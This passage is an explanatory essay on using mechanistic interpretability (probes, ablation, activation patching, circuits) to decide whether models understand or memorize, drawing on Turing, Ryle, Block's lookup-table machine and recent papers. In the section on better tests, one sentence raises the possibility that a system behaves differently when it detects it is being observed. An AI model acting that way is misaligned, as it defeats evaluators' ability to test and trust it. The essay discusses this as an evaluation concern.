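# Using mechanistic evidence to settle whether a model understands or merely memorizes

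## The question and the tools for answering it

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies the steps by which neural networks turn inputs into outputs. Most other assessments of a network use only its answers. People have long disagreed about whether a network that answers correctly understands the subject or has merely memorized its training material, and its answers often can't settle this because either could produce the same ones. Evidence about the internal steps sometimes can, but only once people agree on what they mean by understanding.

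*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP stores a finite list of observed times and distances. EQUATION stores no observations and computes d = ½gt², where t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%. EQUATION does worse because its formula leaves out air resistance.

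Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who accept all these facts but disagree about which system understands falling objects better. Dr Benchmark favors LOOK-UP because Dr Benchmark considers test performance at least part of understanding. Dr Decode considers a test score only indirect evidence and favors EQUATION because it contains the relation between time and distance, which LOOK-UP's list leaves implicit at best.

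The dispute is about what *constitutes* understanding rather than what is *evidence* of it. People often conflate the two, usually without harm. A law graduate who passes the bar exam probably understands the law, because most people who pass have studied, practised and reasoned in ways that carry over to real cases. This inference relies on assumptions about humans that may not hold for a machine with the same score.

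Dr Benchmark, who cares only about performance, can still prefer EQUATION to LOOK-UP without looking inside either system, because EQUATION gives a sensible distance for a time missing from the list, while LOOK-UP gives nothing. Mechanistic evidence is still useful to Dr Benchmark because it supports predictions about untested cases. For Dr Decode, it bears directly on whether a system understands, but Dr Decode then has to say which internal structures count as understanding. The usual candidates are compression, counterfactual robustness and systematic rule use.

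### What a network keeps and what a test can show

The reader knows in advance what is inside LOOK-UP and EQUATION, but nobody knows in advance what is inside a trained neural network. A network is a long calculation, mostly multiplications and additions, arranged in layers. Its *weights* are the numbers it multiplies by. A training program adjusts the weights little by little to reduce the network's errors on a collection of examples, the *training data*. Anything the network retains from training is stored in its weights. The *activations* are the intermediate results, which the network calculates afresh for every input, so they reflect whatever it does with that input.

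*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the weights as implementing an algorithm, with different parts of the network carrying out different steps. Developers design the training process but not the algorithm that emerges from it, so even they face an open question about whether the network learned a list or a formula.

The standard check is a held-out test, in which researchers set some examples aside, train the network on the rest, and then test it on the examples it hasn't seen. Correct performance on those examples is called generalization. The check is harder to run on a language model, a network that predicts the next piece of a text, because the training data include much of the public internet and may contain the test questions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability,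 cites evidence that a single copy of a test in the training text can inflate the score. The survey also notes that even with clean data, two models can give identical answers by entirely different computations.

*Modular addition*, a task small enough to write out in full, makes this easier to see. It means adding two whole numbers, dividing by a fixed number (the modulus), and keeping the remainder. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14, and 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12. In symbols, 9 + 5 ≡ 2 (mod 12). With the numbers 0 to 11, there are 144 possible questions. Suppose a network trains on 100 of them and then answers the other 44 correctly. A general procedure for modular addition would explain this, and a table of the 100 training answers would not. But a table combined with a rule for swapping the two numbers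 would also answer many of the 44, since 5 + 9 and 9 + 5 have the same answer. The held-out test therefore rules out a simple table but not some more sophisticated explanations.

### Three meanings of "mere memorization"

People who say that a model has only memorized can mean quite different things, and each calls for a different test.

**Verbatim recall** is the plainest form of memorization. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) gave models 50 tokens of a book (a token is a word or a piece of one) and calculated the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted the passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%. Even 0.1% is high for an exact match, because the probabilities of the tokens multiply: a model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would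 reproduce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. Across 14 models and 200 books, most models had not memorized most books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was a striking exception for some titles, and the team extracted a nearly perfect copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* starting from its first few words. Interpreting this result doesn't require examining the model's internals, because a match that long has no plausible explanation except that the text is in the weights in some form.

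Some definitions of memorization control for repetition in the training data. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) lists several variants, including *k-eidetic* memorization, in which a string appears in at most k training examples and some prompt can extract it from the model.

LOOK-UP has a table of input-output pairs. A model can hold the pair "capital of France, Paris" without being able to recite any sentence it came from, so *FictionalQA* (2025) separates factual memorization, where the content survives in new words, from verbatim memorization. A model can only store a fact like this, because no rule would yield the name of a capital. Memorization counts against a model when a rule does exist and the model has stored the cases instead.

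*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) describes a now-classic experiment on how much a network could store in this way. At the time, researchers commonly attributed large networks' success on new data to limits that their design or training method placed on what they could fit. Zhang and colleagues took CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and replaced every label with a random one, so that a picture of a frog might be labeled a truck. This left no rule to learn. They then trained standard image networks on the relabeled photographs without changing the settings.

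| Labels on the training images | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

Those figures are for one small version of the Inception network, with about 1.6 million weights. Random guessing among the ten categories would score 10%. Training on random labels increased the training time by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has about a million images and a thousand categories, a larger network still reached 95.20% on random labels. On CIFAR10, the networks could fit the data even after the team replaced the pictures with random noise.

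Zhang and colleagues also proved that a very simple network can fit arbitrary labels. For any n examples, each consisting of d numbers, a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any set of labels. The construction is close to a lookup table. It uses d multipliers to turn each example into a single number, different for every example, and puts the examples in order of that number. The network has n internal units, each with a threshold just below the corresponding example's number, so the first example switches on one unit, the second switches on two, and so on. The construction then sets the output weights one at a time, in the same order. Each new weight corrects the answer for the newest example without changing the earlier answers, because the earlier examples do not switch that unit on. Unlike a lookup table, the network also produces an output for examples outside the original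 n, but nothing in the construction makes that output correct.

The experiment does not show that networks trained on true labels memorize in the same way, because storage alone could not produce a test accuracy of 86%. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes only that these networks generalize on natural data even though they are flexible enough to fit noise. A perfect training score is therefore no evidence that a network has learned a rule. When Zhang and colleagues scrambled only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, while accuracy on new images declined gradually as the share of scrambled labels rose. A single network had learned the remaining regularity and also stored the exceptions, so the question of whether a whole network memorizes or generalizes may not have a single answer.

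**Reliance on surface statistics** differs from both, since the model follows a cue that usually goes with the right answer and may have no stored copy of the case. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, give the example of a model that correctly answers "France" when asked where Paris is, but also answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless string with the same sequence of parts of speech. To measure this effect, they further trained OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on sentences in which each kind of fact (such as a person's birthplace or a book's genre) always came in its own grammatical pattern. The largest model then completed 94% of the facts in the familiar wording and 93% when words were replaced with ones of opposite meaning. Accuracy fell to 40% when the same facts were put into a pattern that belonged to another kind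 of fact.

A table keyed on the name "Paris" would still have worked after that last change, so the model must have relied partly on the sentence pattern. But when the team filled the familiar pattern with random words, accuracy fell to 13%, so the nonsense question about Paris is more of an extreme case than a typical one.

### Looking inside

Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: break it into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. The parts researchers look for are features and circuits.

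A *feature* is a pattern of activations that represents some property of the input. If a layer has a thousand activations, each input corresponds to a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A feature is often a direction in that space, and points lie farther along it when the property is more strongly present. Researchers work with directions because a single neuron, one unit in a layer, often responds to several unrelated things. Finding a feature can show that a network distinguishes, for instance, singular from plural nouns, but not how it uses that distinction.

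A *circuit* is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. One well-studied circuit completes repeated sequences. If an invented name such as "Velda Thrunk" appears early in a text and "Velda" appears again, many language models predict "Thrunk". Barez and colleagues recount that in a small model, two components produce this prediction together. One attaches to each word a record of the word before it. The other uses those records to find what followed "Velda" the first time, and copies it. A circuit of this kind is about the best possible evidence against recall, because it shows how the model computes the answer from the input, and the same steps would work for a name that no training text contains.

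The remaining tools test such hypotheses. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. The simplest version computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the list of activations, W and b are numbers the probe learns, and g turns the result into a prediction. If the predictions are accurate, h contains information about the property. But the probe can itself memorize, so researchers train a second probe on random labels, in a small-scale check similar to the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. They then subtract the second probe's accuracy from the first's. A large difference suggests that the information came from the activations rather than from the probe.

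A successful probe shows only that a model's internal state carries information about something, not that the state represents it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one could work out the word from the ripples, yet no one would conclude that the pond represents the word. On the mainstream philosophical accounts they draw on, a state that represents something must also be capable of misrepresenting that thing and must influence behavior in a way that suits the task.

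This worry is practical as well as philosophical. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the activations at the objects' positions for others changed the model's answer, although probes there could recover little about the count. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the activations at those positions, but swapping them no longer changed the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar mismatch in a model that judges statements true or false: many of the features that a probe used had little effect on the model's verdict.

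To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change something. *Ablation* removes or zeroes a part of the network. If performance on the task collapses, but doesn't when researchers remove a random part of the same size, the task depended on the ablated part. If performance doesn't change, the result is ambiguous, because another part may have taken over.

An *intervention* sets an internal state to a chosen value and observes what happens to the output. In the most common form, activation patching, the value comes from a different run of the same network. Millière and Buckner give a simple case. Run a language model on "The capital of France is" and save its activations. Then run it on "The capital of Germany is", but replace the activations of one component with the saved ones. If the answer moves from Berlin towards Paris, that component carried information about the country and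 the model was using it. Researchers often express the size of the shift as a fraction:

R = (M_patched − M_Germany) / (M_France − M_Germany)

Here M measures how strongly the model prefers "Paris" to "Berlin" in each run. A value near 1 means the patch almost fully restored the French answer, and a value near 0 means it had almost no effect. Researchers disagree about how far to trust explanations built from such results, but a claim that a network uses some piece of information needs at least one such result to support it.

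Dr Decode needs them too. Chen and colleagues observe that we would hesitate to credit someone with understanding Newton's law of gravitation if they commonly misapplied it, even if a brain scan found the law encoded in their head. We should be just as hesitant to credit a model with understanding because it contains a formula that doesn't affect its output. EQUATION does use its formula to make predictions, and an intervention would show this. If we reduced the stored value of g to about a sixth, as on the Moon, every predicted distance would shrink in the same proportion, including distances for times that nobody has ever asked about. LOOK-UP has no such value to change, so getting lunar answers from it would mean rewriting its entries one by one.

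## The view that understanding is what a system can do

Dr Benchmark holds a version of what Chen and colleagues call an *ability-based* account. On such accounts, a system's understanding consists of what it can do, and its internal workings matter only because they cause its abilities. Those abilities include what the system would do with questions that nobody has asked yet, which a score from one test doesn't record. Dr Benchmark can therefore prefer EQUATION despite its lower score.

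The best-known precedent is the game Turing (1950) proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* to avoid arguing over what "think" means. He wrote that if the word's meaning depended on how people commonly use it, we might as well use an opinion poll to find out whether machines can think. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place. Instead of asking whether machines can think, Turing asks whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before.

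Turing was writing about thinking in general, but one of his replies to critics is about the difference between understanding and memorizing. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing answered that by this standard we could never be sure that other people think either. In practice we adopt a "polite convention that everyone thinks", and when we doubt whether someone understands a subject, we question them, as examiners do in a *viva voce*, an oral exam that can show whether a student has merely learned something "parrot fashion".

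In Turing's example, an examiner questions the author of a sonnet that compares someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the author replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the author says nobody would take it as a compliment. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Dickens's Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison. The author answers that people who mention a winter's day mean a typical one. A recording of the sonnet would be useless here, because each question depends on the last answer. Turing thought that if a machine could keep this up, Jefferson would no longer call it "an easy contrivance".

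A second precedent is Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use in a language. Chen and colleagues note that others have extended this idea to understanding, so that someone understands "bottle" if they can use the word appropriately in different contexts. Wittgenstein denied that this requires any particular representation in the head.

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) attacked the view, which he traced to Descartes, that mental events can be observed only by the person who has them. If words like "logical" and "stupid" reported such private events, no teacher or examiner could ever know whether they had used them correctly. But teachers and examiners generally do use them correctly, and they know how to fix their mistakes. Ryle compared the view to the error of a visitor who has seen Oxford's colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the university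 is. The university is the way those things are organized, not another building. By the same reasoning, someone who has watched a student solve new problems and explain the method to a friend shouldn't then ask where the understanding is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* notes that many readers take Ryle to have defended *philosophical behaviorism*. Much of his account concerns what people *would* do, although the label can suggest that he cared only about what they visibly do. EBSCO's *The Concept of Mind by Gilbert Ryle* gives the example of a sleeping man who knows French. He isn't using his French, but he would respond appropriately if someone woke him and spoke French to him. No single response would be enough to show that he knows the language.

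### Hills's six abilities

"Use" and "skill" leave open which skills count. The philosopher Alison Hills lists six abilities for one kind of understanding, understanding *why* something is so. If p is the fact and q is the reason for it, these abilities are meant to capture what it takes to treat q as the reason for p, beyond knowing that it is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* sets them out, and the table below applies them to an example. Here p is that a hammer dropped on the Moon takes longer to land than one dropped from the same height on Earth, and q is that the Moon's gravity is weaker. The symbols p′ and q′ stand for a similar fact and its reason.

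| Ability | In the hammer case |
|---|---|
| Follow another person's explanation of p | Follow a teacher's account of the slow fall |
| Explain p in one's own words | Give that account without the teacher's phrasing |
| Conclude p from q | Told that the Moon's gravity is weaker, expect a slower fall |
| Conclude p′ from q′ | Told that some planet's gravity is stronger than Earth's, expect a faster fall |
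| Give q when told p | Asked why the fall is slow, cite the weaker gravity |
| Give q′ when told p′ | Told that the fall is faster on some planet, cite stronger gravity |

A student who has memorized the sentence "the hammer falls slowly because the Moon's gravity is weaker" can answer the question about the Moon but may be unable to answer it about a planet. We could give the student another sentence for each new planet, but Hills argues that a person could collect these sentences and still lack the judgment to form the next one unaided.

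She allows that people have these abilities to different degrees, and that some cases may require further abilities. She has left open whether the abilities are part of understanding or result from it, though she favors the first view.

By the standard of Hills's list, EQUATION hardly understands why anything falls as it does, because a formula that turns times into distances can neither follow an explanation nor give one. A language model at least produces answers of all six kinds on the list, but tests are needed to determine whether it does so reliably enough to meet her standard.

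Sullivan, in *Understanding*, accepts that abilities like those on the list make up understanding why, but argues that they are the same cognitive abilities involved in ordinary knowledge of facts, not practical know-how like riding a bicycle. This objection matters more to Hills, who wants to separate understanding from knowledge, than to Dr Benchmark, who can accept it without changing position.

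Christoph Kelp argues that understanding doesn't require using what one knows. He imagines a being that knows everything, including which facts follow from which, but never draws an inference or makes a prediction, and he thinks it understands everything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that defenders of the ability view can deny that knowing every fact is enough. They can also ask how the being would respond to questions. If it would answer well, it has the abilities and isn't using them, like the sleeping man who knows French. If it couldn't answer even when it tried, it's much less obvious that it understands.

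### The argument from how we judge other people

The case for ability-based accounts starts from how people ordinarily judge understanding. We decide whether a colleague understands tax law by listening to what they say about a difficult return, and perhaps by asking what would change if the client moved abroad. We don't need a brain scan to decide this, and people made such judgments long before anyone knew about neurons.

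This alone proves less than it seems to, because performance may be only evidence of understanding, as a bar exam score is only evidence that someone understands the law. Ryle's complaint is also hard to apply to machines, because he was objecting to a mind that only its owner could observe, and anyone with a copy of a network can inspect its weights and activations.

The stronger step in the argument is that we can work out which internal structures amount to understanding only by studying systems that perform well and finding out what makes them do so. Suppose neuroscientists discovered that an excellent lawyer's brain stored the law in a way they had never seen before. They would add it to the known ways of storing the law rather than conclude that she had never understood it. Conversely, someone who has Newton's law in their head but keeps misapplying it gets little credit for understanding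 it. In both cases we judge by what the person can do, and revise our view of the structure to fit.

Dr Decode can agree about both cases without accepting the conclusion. The case of the misapplied law shows that understanding requires abilities, but leaves open whether it also requires the right structure. The lawyer's case leaves this open too, because we assume that her unusual brain is doing something better than looking up answers. The argument does show that nobody can list the right structures without considering abilities at some point.

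### Belief, acceptance and the limits of probes

People who think understanding depends on inner structure still have to find out which structures a model has. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that current methods based on probes and circuits are too fragile to establish that a model has a particular mental state. They write about belief, desire and intention rather than understanding, but a claim that a model understands something faces a similar problem.

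The method they criticize starts with a candidate internal state and checks it against a list of what the mental state normally does. Beliefs, for instance, should mostly be true, fit together, turn up across different subjects and guide behavior. Researchers look for them by training a probe on a model's activations for true sentences, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican", and for false ones. The results are mixed. One early probe, trained on affirmative sentences, failed on negated ones. Later researchers found a more general direction for truth in large models and, by intervening, could change whether a model treated a statement as true. Others found that two directions fit the data better than one. Friedman and Duede add that a probe for truth might be tracking something that usually accompanies it, such as being widely believed by experts.

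Their main worry would remain even if the probe labeled every sentence correctly. Philosophers distinguish believing something from *accepting* it, which means treating it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. For the length of a trial, a defense lawyer may accept that her client is innocent and build every argument on that, while having no idea whether it is true. Acceptance guides behavior, has to fit with other assumptions, and can occur across many subjects, so it could pass most of the checks for belief.

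Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptances vary with the context and with what is at stake. Suppose an AI agent manages a company's database, and its instructions include the statement that last night's backup succeeded. A probe classifies the statement as one the agent represents as true, and the agent's plans all rely on it. The agent may believe the statement or may only be assuming it for the task. To find out, an experimenter could ask about the backup in a setting where nothing depends on the answer, or raise the stakes by telling the agent to delete the original data. A belief should survive both changes but give way to evidence, such as a log showing that the backup failed, whereas an acceptance might lapse without any new evidence.

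This test would be hard to run because an agent's behavior can change with the stakes while its belief stays the same. Someone who is 95% sure that a backup succeeded will plan a day's work around it but still check before deleting the original, because a 5% chance of losing everything is too high. The experimenter would therefore need to measure the agent's confidence separately, perhaps with small bets, to see whether it changed too.

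Evidence from circuits can be just as ambiguous. Researchers have traced how Anthropic's language model Claude writes rhyming couplets. When the model is heading for a line that ends in "hat", the alternative "cat" can still influence how the line develops. The philosopher Williams took this as a sign that the model lacks the commitment that human intentions involve. Friedman and Duede reply that people often carry out a plan while keeping a Plan B open, so the finding is compatible with a human kind of intention.

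They want researchers to begin by observing behavior across many situations, varying the prompt, the earlier conversation, the tools the model can use, and its training or standing instructions. They take the idea from a dispute in neuroscience. One example in that dispute concerns weakly electric fish, which sense their surroundings through an electric field. Researchers had studied how the fish respond to signals applied across the whole body. By watching the fish hunt, they learned that such signals come mainly from communication between fish, and that prey affects a much smaller area of the body. When they applied signals to smaller areas, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

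The fish example is a good reason to study behavior first, but in that case behavior also led researchers to a mechanism. Friedman and Duede don't reject mechanistic work. A probe might still help in the backup example, since researchers could run one in each of the different situations, though Friedman and Duede reply that designing suitable data for this would be a research task in itself. Their argument is a strong objection to a claim that rests on one probe and one narrow set of sentences, but it doesn't show that mental states, or understanding, consist of behavior.

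### Can better tests answer the objections?

Any test has a finite number of questions, and many different internal processes would give the same answers to all of them. Dr Benchmark replies that we should widen the test. Friedman and Duede recommend *severe* tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis were false. Suppose the hypothesis is that a system can answer any question in some field, but it may only have a list of answers to a fraction f of them. The chance that the list covers all k questions drawn at random is fᵏ. If the list covers half the field, ten questions reduce that chance to about one in a thousand. If it covers 99%, bringing the chance below one in a hundred takes 459 questions.

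The calculation works only if the questions come from the whole field. A tester who picks familiar questions will mostly pick ones that are on the list. It can also be unclear which field a good result covers. If EQUATION predicts falls in a vacuum perfectly, Chen and colleagues ask, does it understand falling objects, or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum? We could test it on a feather dropped in air, but the same question would arise about the next untested case. They see this as one reason a researcher might look inside a system. Friedman and Duede accept that success in one context may not carry over to another, and think researchers should draw cautious, piecemeal conclusions.

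A different objection is that scores become poor evidence once developers optimize for them. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Chen and colleagues report that even top-performing models fit popular tests too closely and struggle when the material shifts slightly. The usual remedy is to write new tests, including adversarial ones designed to expose weaknesses, such as photographs of familiar objects from strange angles. This works until the new tests become popular and developers have a reason to optimize for them too, so somebody has to keep writing more. Turing's oral exam holds up better because the examiner invents the questions during the conversation. But Friedman and Duede raise the possibility that a system will behave differently when it detects that it is being observed, and fresh questions don't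 prevent that.

All these replies require the tester to decide what to vary. Chen and colleagues ask whether this tacitly relies on assumptions about inner structure. If a tester has to specify which features of a problem are relevant and which changes should leave the answer alone, perhaps accounts based on ability and accounts based on inner structure converge in practice.

Some behavioral tests can be chosen without a theory of what is inside the system. A tester examining a system on falling objects will expect its answers to change with the strength of gravity but not with the color of the object, and that expectation comes from physics. Adversarial testing requires more, because the tester has to guess how a system might be getting the right answers by the wrong method. In the earlier example of adding on a twelve-hour clock, a system could combine a table with a rule for swapping the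 two numbers. A tester who never thought of that would have no reason to keep both 5 + 9 and 9 + 5 out of the training data. The choice of test then depends on a theory of what may be inside, even though the verdict still depends only on the answers.

Dr Benchmark can accept this help and still hold that understanding is what a system can do, since a theory can suggest a good question without being part of what understanding is. Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode have to disagree only if two systems would give the same answers to every possible question and one of them is just looking the answers up, like the machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined.

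## The view that understanding depends on how answers are produced

The machine comes from Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block was writing about intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason at all, but others have applied his argument to understanding. He defended *psychologism*, the view that two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation, yet one could be intelligent and the other not, because they process information differently.

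### Block's machine

Before attacking the behavioral view, Block tried to make it as strong as possible. Turing's game relies on a human judge, and people are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum had written a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to key words such as "father", and his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore dropped the judge. In his improved version of the view, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including remarks no interrogator happens to make. He wrote "capacity" so the definition would cover people who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid.

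He then described a machine that has this capacity:

1. Fix the length of the test at, say, an hour. English has a finite number of words and nobody can type more than so many of them in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite.
2. A team of programmers lists every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might imagine what a particular person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.
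3. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
4. The interrogator types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It carries on like this until the hour is up.

A machine could pass Turing's oral exam by playing back recordings if it had one of every possible conversation, though a recording of just one conversation would fail. If the examiner brought up Mr Pickwick, the recordings would include a good answer because the programmers had already thought of the question.

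Block concludes that this machine, which philosophers now call Blockhead, has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares it to a two-way radio, which also emits sensible replies without being intelligent. But the person at the other end of a radio has to hear each question, whereas the programmers finished their work before the conversation began, so the machine, unlike the radio, has the capacity to reply sensibly.

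Dr Benchmark could insist that the machine is intelligent and that Block has changed the meaning of the word. Block replies with a story about Jones, who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but is copying each grandmaster's moves into the other game. When we find this out, we stop thinking he is a genius, and we haven't changed what we mean by "genius". The story shows that people care about how someone produces a performance, but it's a weaker counterexample than the machine. Jones would lose if he had only one opponent, so Dr Benchmark can say that he lacked the ability all along.

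Another reply is that the test shouldn't have a fixed length. Block answers that the programmers could prepare a list for any given length, and that people have a limit too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. We could say that people would go on forever if they had unlimited memory and never got bored or died. But that explanation relies on memory and motivation, which are internal mechanisms, so it concedes Block's point.

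Block claims only that at least one kind of processing, looking up prepared answers, isn't enough for intelligence. If we met Martians who wrote good papers and made good films, he thinks it would be chauvinistic to deny that they were intelligent because their minds processed information very differently from ours. He says that the machine that looks up answers lacks a certain "richness" of processing, but admits that he can't say much about what this richness is.

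### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

Block estimates the size of the list himself. He takes a figure of 10³⁰ for the number of grammatical 20-word sentences, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences for an hour's conversation. The number of conversations is then

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block also describes a smaller machine that stores a branching tree with a single reply to each remark. The total then depends only on the interrogator's 50 sentences and falls to 10⁷⁵⁰. Even a six-question test would need about 10⁹⁰ replies.

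Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because the view he is attacking is about what intelligence *is*. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly, then anything with that capacity must be intelligent, even if it could exist only in a universe with different physics. His answer seems right, and it applies equally to the claim that understanding consists of abilities.

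Dr Benchmark could retreat to a more modest definition, on which a system is intelligent if it replies sensibly without needing resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, thought that avoiding such growth was the whole task of intelligence. But the new condition concerns what happens inside the system, so Block counts it as a concession to psychologism. He also doubts that it would be enough. A computer might simulate every particle in your body and so answer as you would, without any table, and Block thinks that it wouldn't be intelligent either. This is much less obvious, and many people who deny that the table is intelligent would hesitate to say the same of a simulation that included every event in your brain.

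The size of the table matters more when we ask what a real system is doing. Suppose a network has a trillion weights of 16 bits each, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits in total. On Block's figures there are 10¹⁵ possible opening sentences, so the network has less than a fiftieth of a bit for each, which is too little to store a separate reply even to each opening sentence. If it answers sensibly when we draw opening sentences at random from the whole range, it must be doing something other than looking up each reply.

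This rules out Blockhead as an explanation of how a language model converses, but it doesn't rule out simpler tricks like those in Weizenbaum's program, which was about two hundred lines long. Block suggests that a small table combined with a set of such tricks might do as well as ordinary people, who misread questions, get bored and change the subject. For real systems, the serious alternative to understanding is therefore some mixture of stored answers and shortcuts.

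### Three tiers of understanding

Chen and colleagues use the term *model-based* for accounts like Dr Decode's, on which understanding depends on a system's representations, algorithms or other internal properties. Block's argument shows at most that a system answering from a lookup table lacks the right internal properties. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives the fullest recent account of what the right ones would be.

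The view starts from an idea many philosophers share, that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. Wittgenstein wrote of "seeing connections", and the word "comprehend" comes from the Latin for seizing things together. The idea explains what is missing from LOOK-UP. Someone could memorize that an object falls 4.9 meters in one second and 19.6 meters in two without noticing that doubling the time quadruples the distance. Someone who notices this can work out that it falls 44.1 meters in three seconds. Grasping a connection therefore differs from collecting more facts, and it helps with cases nobody has listed.

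Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three kinds of connection. Each requires its own internal structure and builds on the one before.

**Conceptual understanding** connects the different ways the same thing can appear, and it requires a feature. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the company's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to the bridge in several languages, in pictures, and in descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF". A feature for bridges in general would also respond to all of these, so the researchers checked that this feature reached its highest values only for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

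Beckmann and Queloz think that a model's features can misrepresent things, which genuine representations must be able to do. Training keeps internal states that help the model predict text, and this gives a state its function, such as representing a particular bridge. If that state becomes active in response to something else, we can call that a mistake.

**State-of-the-world understanding** connects things to facts that could have been otherwise, such as the bridge's being in San Francisco. It requires links between features, which the model stores in its weights. In a simplified example that Beckmann and Queloz give, the bridge feature enters a layer and the layer produces

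0.9 × "San Francisco" + 1.0 × "completed in 1937" + 0.8 × "designed by Joseph Strauss"

where each phrase stands for a direction in activation space. This tier also includes keeping track of facts that change, as when a network follows the discs on an Othello board.

This tier is the least convincing of the three, because a stored link from the bridge to San Francisco looks a lot like an entry in LOOK-UP. The link is more flexible than a stored sentence, since it starts from a feature rather than a phrase and so works for any description that activates the feature. But the model still has to memorize the fact, because no rule would produce it, and many people would call this knowledge rather than understanding.

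**Principled understanding** connects many facts through a rule, which requires a circuit that computes the right answer for a whole class of inputs. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is a small network that learned to add numbers by rotating around a circle. Its circuit unites many facts about addition using geometric relations that really hold. In their view, the circuit that completes "Velda" with "Thrunk" doesn't qualify. It works for any name, but it only continues a sequence and doesn't reveal what unites a set of facts. Some principles may be deeper than others. Chen and colleagues mention the suggestion that a model containing Newton's laws of motion is deeper than one containing only Kepler's laws of planetary motion, because Kepler's laws follow from Newton's.

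The addition circuit doesn't change once training ends. Beckmann and Queloz call this *crystallized* understanding and contrast it with *fluid* understanding, the ability to work out a new principle while dealing with a new problem. The usual test of fluid understanding is a set of puzzles called ARC. The solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. On a model-based account, a high score would be good evidence of fluid understanding, but researchers would still have to find out how the model arrived at the rules.

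Beckmann and Queloz also hold that language models mix circuits like these with memorized answers and shortcuts, so finding a circuit in a model doesn't show that the model used it to produce a particular answer.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Nobody can build Blockhead and compare it with a person, but Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two real networks that produce the same output but have very different internal structure. Each network draws a single picture of a skull. It takes a pixel's coordinates, x and y, and its distance from the center, d = √(x² + y²), and outputs the pixel's color. The finished picture therefore shows the network's answers to all its inputs, which would be impossible to show for a language model. The team could also picture what each internal neuron does by coloring every pixel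 according to how active the neuron is there.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor chose one or more of 15 pictures as parents, and the site produced the next generation by making random changes to the networks behind them. Visitors had no set target and chose whatever looked interesting. For the second network, Kumar and colleagues took the same arrangement of neurons, gave it random weights, and trained it by gradient descent, the standard training method, to reproduce the Picbreeder skull pixel by pixel. It learned to produce an almost identical picture.

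The skull's left and right halves are roughly symmetrical. In the Picbreeder network, this symmetry appears in the early layers and persists through the later ones. Separate neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network contains a patchwork of irregular patterns, and the two halves of the skull don't match until the final layer.

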